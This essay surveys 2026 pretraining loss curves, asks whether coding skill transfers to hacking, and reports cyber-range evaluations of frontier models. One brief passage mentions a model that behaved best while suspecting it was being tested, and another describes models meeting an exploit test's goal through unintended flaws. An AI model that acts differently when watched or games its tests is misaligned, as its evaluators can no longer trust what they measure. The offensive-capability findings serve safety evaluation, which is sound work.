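If the break is real, OpenAI may have trained on more code, chosen its data better, built larger models or found better algorithms, and AI systems may have sped up its research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a less dramatic explanation that fits the timing. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements, and used computing power that was already available for a run that worked.

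The later releases also fit this account. Spud and GPT-6.2 are about five or six months apart, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months each. gw doesn't claim to be certain of the account, but considers it the leading explanation and thinks METR should have included it.

Simple averages support gw. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.761, or about 0.041 a year. That is about twice METR's old rate and a quarter of its new one. If a company progressed steadily but could not build that progress into a working model until 2026, its results would show a flat line followed by a steep one.

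The explanations imply different results for 2027. If OpenAI was catching up, loss should fall more slowly once it has used its backlog. If AI is speeding up the research, loss should keep falling at about the new rate. The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, more than a year's progress at the old rate, so the fall had not slowed by November. But one more model is weak evidence, and a backlog could have contributed to its result too.

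OpenAI could help settle the question now by publishing the computation and data behind each model. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. If the points fell on one smooth curve, larger runs would explain the break. If the 2026 models lay well below the curve of the earlier ones, better methods or better data would be the more likely explanation. To tell those two apart, OpenAI could train one small model with the old methods on the new data and another with the new methods on the old data. The dates when its researchers found each improvement would show how much of the work had been finished earlier but not yet used.

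### Why test scores show no matching break

Better prediction should show up at least partly in test results. But Techkoll reports that METR found no break in early 2026 in either of two measures that combine many tests into one score. These are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's own index, the MCI, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

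In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, which the loss doesn't measure. A model that reasons well at length can score higher than another whose base model predicts text equally well. The balance between these two abilities has varied over time among OpenAI's models, and both indices let models write as much as they need. The note offers a hypothesis, and METR reviewed it less thoroughly than it reviews its research reports.

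The history of OpenAI's models fits this hypothesis well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared the models' losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to 机器之心, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904, 0.904 and 0.902), but their scores rose from 127 to 142.5 to 149. The gain came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which happens after the loss is measured. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored only 137.

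ECI scores also began rising faster in 2024, when OpenAI's losses were nearly flat. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the best scores started rising about twice as fast when reasoning models arrived, and that only OpenAI's scores sped up at that time. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. So OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and more from pretraining in 2026, which would leave the combined trend fairly smooth.

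If METR's researchers are right, tests that give models little room to reason should show a clear jump in 2026. Two findings support this indirectly. Kaplan mentions an OpenAI finding that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools. Neither finding compares the 2026 models on tests with limited output, which would be the most important evidence.

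### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 机器之心 gives these values from his charts:

| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
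| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but they don't show that Claude is the better predictor, because each company used its own code. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports that one can compare the slopes but not the levels. Even the slopes should be compared with care, because a sample full of routine code leaves less room for improvement.

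Percentages are a somewhat fairer comparison, though they still depend on how much of each loss no model could ever remove. From March 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 1 both came out, to November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by 20%, even with its sharp break, while Anthropic's fell more steadily, by 28%. This also supports the catch-up explanation.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. It fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, which reached 0.250 in April 2026. It then fell by 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, between Mythos Preview and the unreleased November model. Among released models, the drop after April was only 0.013, too little to establish a break in the trend. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the contrast with OpenAI is partly due to OpenAI's loss being fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

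The loss also tracks ability only loosely among some of Anthropic's models. Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher than Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored worse.

### Kaplan's reservations about the loss

Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to using it as a limit on development. His first objection is that the loss misses the effect of reinforcement learning. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

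The second is that developers could raise the loss without making the final product worse. They could, for instance, change how the learning rate declines at the end of training or add other training objectives. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost a company almost nothing. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable but would have a very high loss on any text containing that letter.

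This problem matters less for the records published so far, because no limit existed when the companies trained these models, so they gained nothing from a high loss. It is still a reason to ignore very small differences, such as the one between GPT-4o and o3, because an incidental change in training could produce them.

Kaplan's third objection is that limiting pretraining would push developers to train smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. In audits of four recent Claude models, the ones with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. He considers this evidence preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to suspect that it was being tested.

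### Better algorithms or better data

According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations each. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single training run. Computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because running experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning all require it.

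Researchers usually measure such progress by how many times less computation a newer method needs to match an older one. This gain in efficiency can reflect better data as well as better algorithms, and the difference matters for the supply of code. Better algorithms let developers get further with the data they have, but if most of the gain comes from data, progress still depends on finding or making good data.

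In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effects of newer data and newer recipes separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and a published recipe for building and training a model. They trained small models using combinations of recipes and datasets from different years and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Over the period, newer data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

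The two gains were mostly independent, so they can be multiplied to give a factor of about 44 in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. The 2019 dataset held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later datasets drew on the whole web and used trained filters to choose the most useful pages, so the gain from data reflects both more text and better selection.

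These numbers probably understate what better algorithms do for leading models. The largest experiments used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and many techniques help more at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a design that uses only part of the model for each token saves a tenth of the computation in a small run and three quarters in a very large one.

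Patel and Han acknowledge that many new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, which a small experiment cannot measure. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. Their result still suggests that some of what companies call algorithmic progress is better data, but for these reasons it does not refute Kaplan. They add that if generated data turns out to be of limited use, the main source of progress in pretraining could stall.

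OpenAI seems to have improved more than the size of its training runs. Its loss fell by 16% between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In the formula that Luo and colleagues fitted to code, a hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 9%. The comparison is rough, because the formula's estimate of the lowest possible loss is doubtful and OpenAI used a different sample, but larger runs of the same kind are unlikely to explain all of the fall.

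### What the records imply about training code

A lower loss on code could result from more distinct code, more passes over the same code, a larger share of code in the training mixture, generated code or better filtering. It could equally result from training a larger model on the same files. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include, but neither loss curve shows how much such work contributed.

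Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A run at the limit of 10^26 operations would therefore use about 18 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 50 trillion at 150 tokens per parameter. If half of those tokens were code, the run would need 9 to 25 trillion tokens of code, or two to five times the 4.9 trillion in the latest version of The Stack.

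This is not an upper limit, because a model that uses few parameters for each token can train on a lot of data with little compute. By the same formula, training MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens took only about 6 × 10^24 operations. Anthropic could therefore have used far more code than Microsoft AI did, or less, and stayed below 10^26 operations either way.

Kaplan's figure weakens one argument for an early shortage of training data. In one of the two methods behind their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that a training run in 2028 would use 5 × 10^28 operations, 500 times what most of the 2026 Claude models needed. Other companies may train on a much larger scale, but a developer that can lead the field with smaller runs has less reason to multiply its data every year.

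The fall in losses in 2026 shows that pretraining on code had not reached its limit, although OpenAI's record at the end of 2025 could have suggested that it had, after almost three years with little change. The fall is evidence against the strongest form of the shortage view, but it is compatible with a shortage of public code, since the companies may have made up for one with private or generated code.

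More detailed disclosure seems unlikely soon. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A company could help competitors less and still reveal something useful by publishing its losses on ordinary text and on code. If the loss on code had fallen much faster, more or better code would be a likely cause, but if both had fallen together, the improvement would probably be general.

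## Whether skill at writing code carries over to hacking

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic predict code better than their predecessors and solve harder programming tasks. Whether this also makes them better at breaking into computers depends on how much programming and hacking have in common.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone get past its protections, for instance to read private files. An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of such a flaw. The most serious exploits achieve arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* separates discovering vulnerabilities from developing exploits. The distinction matters because a model can be good at finding flaws but unable to exploit them.

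### Why the skills should overlap

Finding a flaw means reading code closely enough to notice where it does something its author did not intend, which is also how programmers debug. Exploiting the flaw usually means writing code. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that both tasks resemble software development, which AI agents already do well. Steinhardt relied on the same similarity when he forecast that AI's hacking would improve along with its coding.

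For some kinds of flaw, success is also easy to check. Many serious vulnerabilities are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, and standard tools detect these as the program runs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 flaws found by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real. A tester can check an exploit by hiding a secret value where only a successful attack could read it.

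With a checker like this, repeated sampling works much as it does on programming problems. Anthropic searched for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected partners. Each copy of the model focused on a different file, so that the copies would not keep finding the same bug. A thousand runs cost less than $20,000. One run, which cost under $50, found a 27-year-old flaw, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

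Reinforcement learning on tests applies to hacking for the same reason, and exploit tests can give partial credit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, divides writing an exploit into 16 measurable achievements that lead up to arbitrary code execution. Partial credit got a small model started on the robot puzzles it had always failed.

These checkers need as much care as unit tests. In ExploitGym, another exploit test, models sometimes broke in through a different flaw from the one they were meant to use, so a language model judges whether each success counts. In the results reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, each model judged its own successes.

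Other parts of an attack are harder to check or to practise. If a website lets one customer open another's account, nothing crashes, and only someone who knows what the site is supposed to allow can see the mistake. Rating how dangerous a flaw is also takes judgement, because a crash does not show it. Models are getting good at this, though. Expert reviewers agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports.

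Attacking a live network differs even more from programming. The attacker cannot read most of the code, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so trying hundreds of times is risky. The attacker also cannot immediately tell whether they have been detected, since a lack of response may mean that nobody has noticed or that the defenders are quietly watching. An attacker can avoid some of these problems by practising on a private copy of the software. Zhuo and colleagues add that criminals who go after thousands of targets can tolerate failing against most of them.

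Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found signs of these limits in a simulated attack on a company. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that models did much worse in phases for which they had little training data, such as figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code. They also struggled to manage several processes at once, and their activity was fairly easy to detect.

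### What the Codex team found in 2021

OpenAI's researchers looked for this kind of transfer in Codex and found little. They compared it with static analysis tools, which scan source code for known dangerous patterns. Codex was worse at finding vulnerabilities than even rudimentary tools of this kind, and it did not give better or faster results in any of the tests.

It was also poor at writing complete malicious programs. It could write ordinary parts that an attacker might reuse, such as code that encrypts the files in a folder, but it struggled to write inputs that make a program run an attacker's commands. Training on code gave it no advantage over an ordinary language model at writing deceptive emails, because emails have so little in common with code.

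The team concluded that Codex did not particularly help attackers, since existing tools were at least as effective. They noted one possible exception, malware that keeps changing its own code to avoid detection. They also watched online forums for signs of misuse. Users there were keen to automate coding, but none mentioned using language models to write malware.

Another of their experiments suggests that models that are better at programming do not necessarily write more secure code. The researchers had Codex models of various sizes write code that sets up encryption, collected about 30,000 samples, and counted those with settings that experts agree are unsafe. Unsafe settings were common, and the larger models were not clearly better over a tenfold range of sizes, even though larger Codex models solved more HumanEval problems. A program with weak encryption still runs, and the public code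 that Codex learned from contained many insecure examples.

The team's judgement of what such models could do remained accurate for several years. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that around April 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. The comparison with conventional tools no longer holds for the strongest models. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the video software FFmpeg that human reviewers and automated tests had missed for 16 years, although Carlini and colleagues think the flaw would be hard to exploit.

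The Codex team had also predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding context-dependent flaws that rule-based tools tend to miss, such as access wrongly granted to a user. Mythos Preview's discoveries broadly fit this prediction but test it only partly, because the examples that Carlini and colleagues describe are mainly memory errors.

### Hacking ability without hacking practice

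Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking ability to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", which they say also made it better at repairing flaws. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) were most concerned that Mythos Preview could also combine partial results into complete attacks.

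This account supports transfer, but it does not show how much of the gain came from better coding. A model could become a better hacker by persisting longer at long tasks, without learning anything new about code. It may also have learned from security writing in the pretraining data, or from coding practice that happened to involve repairing vulnerabilities, since "not explicitly" rules out neither.

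Two later models, Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, allow a better comparison. Anthropic deliberately avoided training either one on hacking tasks, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The table compares them with Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest hacking model when Opus 5 came out in July 2026.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
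| Open-source targets it took full control of | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench, over repeated attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage operations completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 wrote six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, and targeted training cannot explain the difference if neither model had any. This is good evidence that general improvement carries over to hacking. The absolute numbers are less informative because the Firefox test leaves out some of the browser's normal defences.

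The comparison with Mythos 5 shows that coding skill alone does not determine hacking skill. Opus 5 had the best score of any model on Frontier-Bench, which includes software engineering tasks, and it found flaws about as often as Mythos 5, but it turned far fewer of them into exploits. Finding flaws seems to follow coding skill closely, while exploiting them also requires something else. Mythos 5 may have had more practice at writing exploits, or it may be better at long, difficult work. Anthropic reports that the next version, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all the company's hacking tests.

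Models from developers other than Anthropic have also improved at hacking. After testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the UK institute said hacking ability might be emerging as a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If so, the institute expects further gains to follow quickly.

Comparisons across tests suggest that different hacking skills improve at different times. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported that the best published scores for agents were 78.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of ordinary bugs, but only 28.9% on CyberGym, where an agent must produce an input that triggers a vulnerability in a large project. Scores on two tests of spotting vulnerabilities were 12.9% and 77.8%, so even a single security skill can look weak or strong depending on the test. The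 low CyberGym score proved temporary, and by July Anthropic had stopped using the test because the best models were close to the maximum score.

### Kimi K3 and the missing exploits

Skill at writing code can carry over unevenly to hacking, although security analysts often assume that a better coding model will be a better hacking model. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi 2.7 Code in June 2026, Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, expected its improved coding to help with some security tasks, although no independent test had yet appeared. A month later, a government test of Moonshot's next major model showed uneven results.

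The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3 shortly before its planned release as an open-weight model. Their main test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

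Its general results were much closer to the leaders'. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The index covers more than programming, so the contrast is between hacking and general ability rather than coding alone.

Zero out of 41 is too low to be bad luck if Kimi K3 were as good as the leaders. A model that succeeded on 7% of such tasks would still fail all 41 about one time in twenty. But the count of full exploits makes the difference in ability look larger than it is, as Anthropic's own runs of ExploitBench show:

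| Model | Share of the 16 achievements reached | Full exploits over repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 31% | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 70% | 99 |
| Mythos 5 | 78% | 132 |

Full exploits are very rare until a model can do most of the work, and then they quickly become common. The two tests had different settings, so their scores are only roughly comparable, but a score of 32% with no full exploits fits this pattern. Kimi K3's result looks much like that of Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not optimize for hacking.

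The government test was preliminary, and all its exploit tasks involved the same piece of software. Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, so it could still help an attacker.

### Practice, weakening or a difference in skill

Kimi K3 may have been trained on too few exploits. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, a method called distillation. Claude blocks advanced hacking requests, so its outputs would contain plenty of programming but few exploits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 in particular.

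Experts doubted this accusation. Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, which Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute considered too little time to collect the data, train a model and release it. His objection does not rule out distillation from older Claude models. The missing-practice explanation does not depend on distillation, because any developer that trains mainly on ordinary coding tasks could end up with the same gap. Uren described an earlier evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, released in January, was competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

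A developer could also weaken a model's hacking on purpose. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* quotes the company as saying it experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" such abilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that the model still improved greatly at programming. But its hacking ability stayed similar to that of Opus 4.6, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

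This is some evidence that a developer can limit a model's hacking ability while its coding improves, but it is weak because Opus 4.6 wrote almost no exploits to begin with. To know how much the intervention achieved, one would have to compare Opus 4.7 with the same model trained without it.

Nothing in the government assessment suggests that Moonshot weakened Kimi K3. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, so refusals do not explain its score. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The public versions of those models would have helped an attacker less, so the comparison poorly reflects the risk from each product, though it is a fair measure of ability.

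The remaining possibility is that Kimi K3 is worse at long, exacting work, and that general tests do not show this clearly. A full exploit requires many steps to work together, so a small loss of reliability at each step can make the whole exploit fail. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a broader weakness of this kind. CAISI, the American institute, found that it trailed older American models such as GPT-5 and Opus 4 on both hacking and software engineering tasks.

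Opus 5 wrote 99 full exploits without deliberate training on hacking tasks, which is also evidence that missing practice isn't the whole explanation. Kimi K3 most likely lacked both practice and some of the general skill that would have made up for that. Deliberate weakening is the least likely of the three explanations.

### Removing security material from training data

If hacking depends partly on specialised knowledge, a developer could try to leave that knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) notes that several leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data. In security, Zhuo and colleagues describe filters that remove malware, vulnerable code and leaked passwords.

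Experiments in other areas show that filtering training data can work well. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical ability from models spanning a hundredfold range of training computation or size. The effect grew with scale, and for the largest models, filtering slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computation would have. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, with less harm to other abilities.

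The effect of filtering can also survive further training. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered data, then tried to restore the missing ability with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens. Filtering resisted this retraining better than earlier methods that suppress an ability after training. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them further after release.

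Neither experiment measured hacking. Security knowledge is harder than medical knowledge to filter out without losing skills a developer wants, because a coding assistant can do without most medical knowledge but needs to understand memory errors to avoid and repair them. Zhuo and colleagues argue that filtering would leave the main source of risk in place, because a model that can reason about code can work out an attack it has never read about. A model with access to tools can also look up what it does not know.

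Their argument is plausible, and the results for Opus 5 support part of it. The model found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5, even though hacking tasks were kept out of its training. But leaving out those tasks is different from filtering the pretraining data, which may still have contained a great deal of writing about security. Filtering might hold back exploit development more than the discovery of flaws. Opus 5 lagged at developing exploits, and in the British simulation, performance dropped most sharply where training data was scarce.

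It is also unclear how much removing security material from training data would harm ordinary programming. The Codex team suggested removing insecure code for a different reason, to stop models from imitating it. Such a filter could make a model's own programs safer but leave it worse at recognising flaws in other people's. Anthropic lets all users of Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities because programmers need to do this to write secure software. To measure the trade-off, researchers could train two otherwise identical code models, one without security material, and compare how well each writes, repairs and attacks programs.

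## How far automated attack capability has come

Tests such as ExploitBench show whether a model has a particular hacking skill, but not how big a job it can finish without help. To measure that, researchers compare a model's success on tasks of different lengths, or have it attack a simulated network from beginning to end.

### Measuring a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR developed the measure for software tasks. Researchers time experts on a set of tasks, or ask experts to estimate how long each would take, and then run the model on the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fit an S-shaped curve:

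probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. Because the horizon is measured in expert time, a model with a three-hour horizon may take minutes or a day to finish a three-hour task.

A stricter success rate gives a much shorter horizon. For 80% success, (t/h)^b has to equal 1/4, so if b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% chance of success on four-hour tasks would then have an 80% chance only on one-hour tasks. Growth rates are easier to compare, because both horizons double in the same time if b is the same for every model.

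The estimated horizon also depends on who counts as an expert. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used solving times from human teams in a hacking competition, and its estimate changed with the share of top teams counted as experts. Using faster experts reduces the measured length of every task, which shortens the model's horizon.

### How fast the horizon for hacking has grown

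Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped test Kimi K3, estimates horizons from a suite of narrow hacking tasks. Each task is self-contained and tests a skill such as finding a weakness in a website. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on this suite.

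In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, measured from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. No single model accounts for the faster rate, since leaving out any one gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends. AISI could not tell how far above, because its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and also completed the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Researchers can't estimate the task length at which a model starts to fail if it almost never fails. Six tasks are also a small sample. Even if a model could solve only 61% of such tasks, there would be about a 5% chance that it could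 solve all six in a random sample.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made a separate estimate with METR's method, using 291 tasks and help from ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in 2026.

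| Estimate | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | not stated | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, long trend | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
| Lyptus, recent trend | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Software tasks, from METR's data | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

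The difference between 4.7 and 5.7 months means little, because the two groups used different tasks, periods and success rates. But both groups agree that progress sped up after 2024, which is fairly strong evidence that it did.

AISI calculated the figure for software tasks from METR's results. The time horizons for hacking and programming have grown at similar rates. This fits the view that hacking ability follows coding ability, but does not prove it.

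### What larger token budgets add

These horizons also depend on how much the model may write before the test stops. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from 2 million tokens per task to 10 million, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's recent rate of growth, that is about ten months of progress.

According to a summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so some of the rise may come from the second try rather than the extra tokens. Two independent attempts succeed half the time on tasks where one succeeds 29% of the time. If b is 1, a second attempt with the old budget would raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 7.5. That estimate is probably too high, because models tend to fail the same tasks again.

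AISI deliberately limits each task to 2.5 million tokens because, without the limit, recent models succeed so often that it cannot calculate their horizons. The limit also keeps results comparable over the years, but attackers have no reason to stick to it. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low fixed budget understates their ability the most and makes the trend look flatter than it is.

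### The first simulated network to fall

Breaking into an organisation means combining many separate skills over hours or days. To test whether AI models can do this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" models a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens.

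In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished three. With only ten attempts each, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance.

The later version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes the equipment that controls an industrial plant, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed there because it got stuck in the office computers, so its failure showed nothing about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

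Both ranges were easy targets in important ways, because their designers had planted weaknesses that led step by step to the goal, nobody was defending the networks, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the tests could not show how it would do against well-defended ones.

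### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and a model has to find a way in that the designers did not plant.

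The company's network has separately managed corporate, administrative and research parts. Each model began with a connection to the network but no login. AISI gave it only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the research part's Windows computers.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
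| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of a fault in the test infrastructure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run used 73 million tokens, less than AISI's limit for The Last Ones.

OpenAI released the three models between July and November 2026, so its models went from failing every attempt to solving every completed run in four months at most. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Twelve successes out of twelve rule out luck as the explanation, but they do not prove perfect reliability, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would achieve that about one time in twenty.

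Tests of single skills show a smaller change. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, where Sol scored 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where Sol scored 85%. A modest gain in reliability can look like a sudden leap, as with full exploits on ExploitBench, but it cannot fully explain the Zero Energy result. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges.

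### What the network had and lacked

Zero Energy included many defences that security experts recommend. Staff accounts used a single sign-on system, administrators had a dedicated computer for sensitive work, and the network signed or encrypted its internal traffic. Endpoint protection software, which looks for malicious activity on each machine, ran throughout.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes other conditions that made the test easier than a real attack on a well-run company. No security team watched the network or responded to alerts. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it worked badly on simulated machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models more initial access to internal services than AISI had intended.

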